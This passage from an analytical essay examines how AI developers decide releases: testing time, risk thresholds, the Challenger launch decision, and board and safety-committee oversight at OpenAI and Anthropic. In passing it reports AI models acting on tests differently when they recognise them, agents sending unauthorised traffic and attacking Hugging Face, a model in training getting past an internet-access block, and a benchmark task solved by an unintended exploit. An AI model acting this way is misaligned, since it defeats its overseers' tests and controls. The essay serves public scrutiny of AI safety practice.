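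The label doesn't decide the release either. Once OpenAI had concluded that Astra could do such things, the remaining question was whether its safeguards would stop users, or the model itself, from doing them. So the p in the rule has to be the probability of severe harm with the safeguards in place. OpenAI claimed that the ability was real and the remaining risk was acceptable. Someone who confused this probability with the probability that the model has the ability might think that OpenAI had knowingly released a model that was almost certain to cause a disaster.

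Public accounts of this finding also left out qualifications. In its written statement, OpenAI said that Astra could find and exploit flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, making the claim to reporters without that condition. Neither version mentions Irregular's failures. Omitting the condition made the model sound more dangerous, whereas "below the threshold" in biology makes it sound safer.

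### Who should decide

Technical staff are usually the best people to estimate p, but their training gives them no special authority over L and D. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the underlying argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

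One objection to Rudner's argument is that scientists can report a probability and let others act on it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 5%. This reply is less convincing than his main argument, since the scientist could give a range instead. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly on the basis of the form in which they have to communicate. AI testers are in this position when a framework requires them to choose between "High" and "Critical".

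Some questions about risk may also be beyond any practical test. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in scientific terms but can't be answered by scientific methods. His best-known example was a very low dose of radiation. To check directly whether it raised the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, researchers would need about eight billion mice. The chance that a released model leads to a catastrophe is a similar question, since nobody can repeat the release many times to measure how often one occurs. Weinberg accepted that the public had a right to take part in debates about such questions.

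Heather Douglas, another philosopher, argued in 2000 that values enter well before the final decision. She discussed studies of dioxin in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. Whoever classifies the borderline cases risks either a false alarm or a missed danger. METR faced much the same choice when it decided how to count Sol's cheating. Philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s had hoped to justify scientific claims by reason and evidence alone, as Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*.

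These arguments support giving people other than the testers a say, but they support some non-technical deciders more than others. A chief executive has no more right than an engineer to decide what risks strangers should bear, and has a larger stake in D. The arguments apply better to elected officials and the regulators they appoint. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, while each AI developer applies thresholds in its own way. Officials have their own biases, though, and may care more about beating a foreign rival than about either loss.

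Whoever makes the release decision may be tempted to interfere with the estimate of p. For example, an executive might want to release a model at p = 5% when the board has set a limit of 1%. The executive could argue openly that the board underestimates the downsides of delay, but pressing the testers for a lower p might be easier, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

The US National Research Council's 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how serious a harm is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The report recommended that agencies keep the two distinct, publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and follow common guidelines for the judgement calls in between. It did not recommend moving assessors into a separate organisation, partly because they need to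 know what decision their work will inform.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in law and politics, doubted that anyone could draw the line so cleanly. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she examined the scientific committees that advise American regulators on chemicals, drugs and food. She found that advisers routinely mixed scientific and political judgements and negotiated with officials over where science ended. Much of the evidence on Astra and Sol fits her account. OpenAI's threshold of 0.60 and its reading of "many" hardened systems both depend partly on which risks it thinks deserve attention. Its advisory group also both assesses the model and advises on its release.

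Jasanoff's objection is a good reason to distrust a company that claims its assessments are purely technical, but a weaker reason to let executives edit them. Testers can't avoid judgement calls, but they can report the result under each defensible choice, as METR did for Sol. Whoever makes the release decision then has to choose openly which result to rely on, and others can ask why.

### The certainty trough

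Even a full report won't help if its readers are too confident in it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance. The people most closely involved in producing the test data doubted the missiles' accuracy because they knew what assumptions had gone into the figures. Opponents of the missiles also doubted it, including supporters of bombers, who were promoting a rival weapon. The most confident people were those who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the data. If you plot uncertainty against distance from the data, it starts high, dips in the middle and rises again. MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough". Collins's remark that distance lends enchantment describes only the first half of this curve.

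Executives, investors and friendly officials are likely to be in the trough, because they want the model to succeed and rely on figures that other people produced. OpenAI's testers, for instance, doubted Astra's perfect ExploitBench score partly because, on one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different published flaw from memory. An investor who hears only the 100% score has no reason to doubt it. Similarly, before the loss of Challenger in 1986, NASA's managers rated the risk of flying the space shuttle lower than its engineers did.

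When applying the decision rule, someone in the trough is likely to treat a rough estimate of 5% as exact, or a risk "below the threshold" as zero. The obvious precaution is for the people making the decision to question the testers directly, rather than rely on a manager's summary that leaves out the caveats. But MacKenzie's curve is a sketch based on one technology, and it describes who has doubts, not who is right. Testers can worry about flaws that don't affect the result, and a competitor may doubt a model's safety mainly because it wants the launch delayed.

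## Launch dates and the time left for testing

Testers' estimates of risk are less reliable when they have less time to test. Executives usually choose the launch date, and their reasons may be unrelated to the tests, such as a rival's announcement or a conference. Testing comes last, so if training runs late, testers have less time before the launch. They can then drop some tests, run others on an earlier version of the model, or delay the report until after the launch.

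Companies seem to time their releases around each other. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Panter (2026), in *Working Notes*, a personal blog, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 came out within 45 minutes of it. This could be a coincidence, but more likely one company had a model ready and waited for the other. In that case, the rival's release determined the date but did not necessarily reduce the time for testing. Testing suffers when executives set the launch date before the model is finished.

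### GPT-4o and the launch party

OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, into a single week in spring 2024 despite complaints from staff, according to a Washington Post story from that July. The company's leaders had set a May launch date, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which was only a few months old.

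The Post also spoke to an anonymous representative of the preparedness team. He confirmed that the tests had been done in a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said there was enough time to complete them. In April he and the company's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

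The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because a bad result could still stop the new version, but it also meant that almost no result could change the launch date. The plan would have helped only with dangers obvious enough to appear within a week.

Some testing began well before that week. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, outside red-teaming started in early March, about two and a half months before launch. The passage appears in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of testing times that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, and which asks readers to check the originals. So red-teamers had already worked on early versions, and the single week applied to the formal tests for catastrophic risk, which had to wait for the new version. OpenAI published the system card in August, nearly three months after the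 launch, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's own GPT-4o exercise to the same month.

### From six months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and was competing with Google, Meta and xAI.

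The newspaper's sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two of their complaints. OpenAI had committed to using custom datasets and fine-tuning, meaning further training on specialised material, to test whether someone could adapt a model for uses such as making biological weapons. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, intermediate versions that the company went on developing, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

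OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It cited efficiency gains from automated testing, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

Eight sources are a lot for a story like this, and OpenAI's reply didn't deny that testing had become faster. But "six months to days" probably exaggerates the change, since it compares the whole testing period for GPT-4 with the time that some testers got for later models. At least one outside group got more time for o3 than for its predecessor. In miclchen's collection, METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, and 15 days for o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini. (METR itself put the second period at three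 weeks.)

METR was unhappy with how limited its o3 evaluation was. In Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR says it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" with only simple software around the model, and expects that more effort would have brought out higher performance. Some readers took this as a claim that METR's time had shrunk since o1, though it had little time with either model. A correction, repeated in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, explains that METR hadn't meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1.

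### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks, but it published no model card, Google's name for a system card. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the promises this appeared to break. At the White House in 2023, Google had pledged to publish reports on all major new public models more powerful than the existing best. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

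Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that the card lacked detail on outside testing and that Google had refused to confirm whether UK AISI had taken part. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports both the letter and the reply.

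The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google had called the March version a "preview" and promised a fuller report for the final one. The lawmakers wanted deployment to mean the moment when the public can use a model. Their definition is better for safety because people can misuse a preview just as well as a final version.

Google may well have finished its tests in March and needed three more weeks to write them up, so the late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. But outsiders couldn't check this at the time, and if the report had contained a serious finding, thousands of people would already have been using the model. OpenAI also published its card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after release. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did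 better on many benchmarks.

### How much time testers get in 2026

The European Union's code of practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. Outside testers have seldom had that long, judging by the cases that miclchen collected:

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
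| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's count |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

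These figures don't fall steadily, and they include only cases where someone disclosed the time. METR received a first version of GPT-5 four weeks (20 working days) before launch, although its evaluation took three weeks. The shortest time in the table is three working days, for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first version of that model 12 days before launch and gave no formal assessment, because it expected the experiments it needed to take much longer. UK AISI tested Astra, but it got no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before that model's launch in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

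Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less can try known attacks and public benchmarks, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Longer periods have drawbacks too. Company staff must supervise the testers, the launch may be delayed, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version customers get.

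Testers also do less testing than the number of days would allow. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests, so a tester with ten days might do only two or three days' worth of work. Larger tests also use more computing power. And because models now do so well on routine cyber tests, someone has to pay for harder ones. The testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a benchmark of serious unpublished software flaws and found that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty. One AI company suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead, which might cost less but risks the model attacking someone.

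Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a misaligned model could do damage before any launch. That would also make testers less dependent on the launch date, though they would have to work with unfinished models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Anyone could then see whether the time spent checking was shrinking relative to the time spent building.

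### What a week of testing can find

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a model has a hazard that takes m days to find on average, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day that they haven't found it yet. The probability that they find it within T days is then:

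P = 1 − e^(−T/m)

If m is 60, testing has an 11% chance of finding the hazard in seven days, a 39% chance in 30 days and a 95% chance in 180 days. The window for US government review is 30 days.

Now suppose that automation makes the search six times faster, cutting the average time to find the hazard to 10 days. A week of testing would then find it 50% of the time, which is a big improvement and gives Heidecke's argument some support. But 180 days of the old testing would find it 95% of the time, and to match that in a week, automation would have to make the search about 26 times faster. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for how much automation speeds up its testing.

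A week of testing that finds nothing should therefore lower testers' estimate of the risk only slightly. If they initially thought there was a 20% chance that the hazard existed, a clean week at the slower rate should lower their estimate to 18%, while 180 clean days should lower it to about 1%. Someone with a risk limit of 9%, like the more permissive person in the earlier example, would withhold the model after the clean week but release it after the 180 clean days.

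Short tests can also look more successful than they are. If a model has ten such hazards, each taking 60 days to find on average, testers have a 69% chance of finding at least one within a week. Readers may take that discovery as a sign of thorough work, even though a week of testing misses about nine of the ten hazards on average.

The formula's rate isn't constant in practice, because testers may spend the first days setting up and then find the easy problems quickly. Short tests are also better than the formula suggests when testers have already worked on earlier versions similar to the final model, or when some of the preparation is done in advance. OpenAI's rehearsals for GPT-4o, for example, meant that less of the week was spent on preparation. However, the formula also leaves out the time needed to fix hazards after they are found.

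Some hazards may never appear in the tests, however long they run. A model may recognise a test and behave well, or a problem may appear only in a kind of use that nobody thought to try. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. Staff found them during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, and automating the old tests would not have caught them.

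### Challenger and the management hat

The best-known study of a launch that went ahead despite a warning is about the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings should have kept the gas in, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and NASA had never launched a shuttle on such a cold morning.

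On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's staff asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had backed his engineers until then, joined the three other managers in recommending the launch.

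The remark can make it seem that managers knew the danger and put the schedule first. The presidential commission that investigated the accident came close to that view, concluding that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded from NASA's records that the managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find misconduct when she began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after a flight in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but they investigated, ran tests, calculated a safety margin and classed the risk as acceptable. They did the same when later flights brought worse damage, each time comparing it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the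 "normalization of deviance", meaning deviation from what engineers had first expected of the O-ring joint. Managers and engineers approved it together through official reviews.

This history also explains why the warning failed that evening. The engineers had helped declare the joint acceptable, and now they had to show why one more flight was different. Their evidence looked mixed, since gas had leaked past O-rings on the coldest flight but also on one at 75°F. They hadn't compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. When the commission later did, it found O-ring damage on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

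Vaughan accepts that the schedule mattered, but argues that people had absorbed its demands so thoroughly that carrying on seemed normal to them. Her account explains better than the commission's why the engineers themselves kept approving flights in the years before 1986. It is less convincing about the private talk at Thiokol, where a senior manager asked a colleague to stop thinking like an engineer.

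### Whether AI laboratories follow the same pattern

Gradual acceptance is easiest to see in the standards that companies apply to their evidence. By early 2026 Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its autonomy tests, which could no longer show whether a new model was safely below the limit. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. Asking people who use the model every day is reasonable when the tests have stopped working, but if the next decision also rests on a survey, people may begin to treat surveys as normal evidence. Testing times of about a week could become normal in the same way, since nothing terrible has followed most launches. Those launches are weak reassurance about the next one, because each new model differs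 from the last far more than one shuttle flight differed from another.

The Hugging Face incident is a less exact parallel. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from its agents in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. NASA's engineers had studied the O-ring damage and accepted it, whereas OpenAI's seem not to have understood what they saw. Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, fits better. Large organisations divide up information so that few people can put the pieces together. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

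The GPT-4o launch fits her theory poorly. Employees objected at the time, and the preparedness representative told the Post that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" People who have come to accept a deviation don't usually talk like that. Leaders set a date, and staff knew it was hurting the tests, which is much closer to ordinary schedule pressure. In the case of Google's missing report, it also seems more likely that the company gave its written promise a lower priority than that it had forgotten it.

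In July 2026 safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. If they had, the company broke its own rule, and Vaughan's theory isn't needed to explain it. But that depends on how the models are classified, and OpenAI rated none Critical until September. Companies have also treated anomalies as reasons to stop. OpenAI suspended internal access to its long-task model after finding failures, and executives paused other work that summer.

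Vaughan could read years of NASA's internal reviews and the sworn testimony of people on both sides of the teleconference, but outsiders have nothing comparable for AI laboratories. People inside an organisation also tend not to notice when their own standards change gradually, so few complaints would be weak evidence that the standards aren't changing. A fixed figure, such as the European code's 20 business days, at least gives outsiders a baseline for measuring any change.

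## Boards, safety committees and the power to stop a release

A minimum testing time has little effect if the person who wants to launch can waive it. Several people at a large developer can object to a release, and a few can stop it. Their power depends on whether they hear about problems in time and whether the chief executive can overrule them or change the rules they apply.

### Who has the final say

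OpenAI's chief executive makes release decisions, which the board can reverse, and has most of the power over the rules in the company's Preparedness Framework. For both releases and changes to the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it a little harder for the chief executive to overrule the group quietly.

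Changes to OpenAI's other rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, get more scrutiny. The company's lawyers run the process. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for the company's models in the European Union. OpenAI must publish these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The directors receive the changes "for oversight", which isn't the same as a vote, though the main board could presumably still use its general power to reverse a decision.

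Anthropic divides the power more. Under its May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on releases together, and the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The February 2026 revision requires the board and the Trust to jointly approve decisions based partly on marginal risk. Anthropic doesn't need this approval if it defends a release on other grounds.

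In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and a firm promise earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, which cover decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, safety culture and transparency, and two others reviewed the scores.

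| Company | Governance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

The median governance score was 20%. A company that copied its competitors' best rule on each criterion would score 75%, so most of the missing rules already exist somewhere in the industry. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive whose job is to manage risk. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon described no such post. Most of the twelve frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The chief executives of Google, Meta and Amazon can presumably stop any product, but outsiders have little information about who else would have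 to approve a model's release.

These scores rate documents, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, while a careless one could score well if its lawyers draft a good policy. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the revised version. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came second.

The power to change a safety framework can matter as much as the power to apply it. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds, so whatever xAI's reasons were, it could not then be accused of breaking them. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of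 their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to make the commitments in them vaguer.

### What directors hear

Directors can stop only the releases they know about. The best evidence comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers chose several to support his case, and some had fallen out with Sam Altman years earlier.

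Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until November 2023, when she resigned after Altman's reinstatement. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she testified that she had thought the nonprofit's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. By 2023, she said, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

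Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one launch in ten has a serious problem and the chief executive tells the board about half of these problems. If a briefing mentions no problem, the chance that there is one is still 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. Directors who believe that the chief executive reports everything will assume it is zero. If employees also independently tell the directors about half the problems, the chance falls to about 3% when neither source mentions one. Giving the directors a veto doesn't change these figures, because they would use it only on problems they had heard about.

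Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. OpenAI's executives could reasonably have seen ChatGPT as a minor launch, since the model behind it was not their most capable, but the directors might have wanted to make that judgement themselves.

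Directors also have to understand what they are told. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court she worried that the replacements for two directors who left in 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains that the companies agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before later uses of it.

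In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the panel's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Microsoft evidently had the model and ran the search engine, so it could launch without the panel. Reviewers have a much stronger veto if they control access to the model, or if the people who do will wait for their decision.

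McCauley learned of the test informally after a board meeting. Windows Central, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that an employee told an independent director about it, and that Altman had been at the meeting. He had not mentioned the test there, but it is unclear what he knew. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, so Altman may have had nothing to report. However, if OpenAI advised against the plan, someone there must have known about it.

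According to the Journal's 2025 investigation, Altman told the directors that same winter that the panel had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. An executive could make this mistake honestly, for example by treating informal agreement as approval. Either way, the directors would not have discovered the mistake if Toner had taken Altman's word.

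Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar episode at the trial. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the panel. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to a report by The Verge that TechYes reposted. Murati now runs a competing company, but she spoke under oath and had checked the claim at the time, so her account deserves considerable weight.

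Her testimony concerns what Altman said, and doesn't establish that the model skipped its review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer assumed that Molo's facts were right and had no evidence of his own.

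Some press accounts conflate these episodes. According to an article on SarkariForms, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review before its launch in India. The dates suggest two separate events, since Microsoft's test in India took place in 2022 and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023.

Altman rejected Musk's claims. When Molo confronted him with former directors' accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He called his 2023 removal an "incredible betrayal". Part of Murati's testimony also helps him. She described her criticism as "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed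 Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims were about the charity and its money, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told colleagues about safety reviews.

### Giving a committee a veto

In May 2024 OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, with chief executive Sam Altman as one of the committee's leaders, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI forms safety committee and starts building next AI model*. Altman would therefore have helped advise the board on his own decisions. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI turned the group into an independent board committee that September. In a statement for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a major release "until safety concerns are resolved".

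A board that gives a safety committee the power to stop a release can usually take that power back. This became harder at OpenAI in October 2025, when the company restructured and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Under the conditions they set, the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee's chair may attend meetings of the commercial arm's board but may not be a member of it. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. On safety questions, the commercial arm's directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' returns.

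Committee members still have to find out what is happening inside the company. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the foundation's board and the committee, and became a non-voting observer on the commercial board. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that a day later Christiano warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who can read the evaluations himself and who criticises the company in his first week is less likely to accept a reassuring summary. But Christiano is only one member, and he asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

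A veto over releases also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before anyone had asked for approval of a release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exerts influence mainly by appointing directors. The company designed it to elect a growing number of them, eventually a majority of the board. Trustees who think the company is being reckless can therefore choose different directors, who can replace the chief executive. The threat is serious, but carrying it out takes time, and a launch may be only days away. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Newer rights to approve some decisions and request outside reviews involve the trustees more directly in individual releases.

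### Anthropic narrows its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It weakened this promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

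Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong safeguards. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument is reasonable if rivals would take the paused company's place, but weaker if a pause would persuade some of them to slow down too, or give governments a reason to act.

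The condition has a drawback even if the argument is right, because at most one company can have a significant lead at any time. If every developer adopted the same rule, all but one would be free to continue, and in a close race nobody would have to stop. The company also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, when admitting to one would be expensive.

OpenAI's framework has a milder clause of this kind. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it says so publicly, judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI's last condition limits how far OpenAI could lower them, but successive small cuts by several companies could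 still add up.

In August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. Days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* calls the contrast a "script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic argued that its commitment hadn't changed and that its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause. Its narrower promise may therefore not have affected its decision that month.

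### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times between August and November. The causes and results differed:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Main finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | Limited release on 3 September |
| Announced 18 August | Training of models for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned training run | Models were outgrowing the existing safeguards and monitoring | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
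| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model in training got past a block on internet access | Work resumed after 11 days |
| Late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions | OpenAI still listed it as held back on 18 November |

OpenAI paused any activity involving its Astra model that lacked safeguards such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also promised to have government agencies and independent safety organisations assess the model's cyber abilities before launch, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. The restrictions delayed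 some research, and the finding about Astra's cyber abilities shaped its staged release in September.

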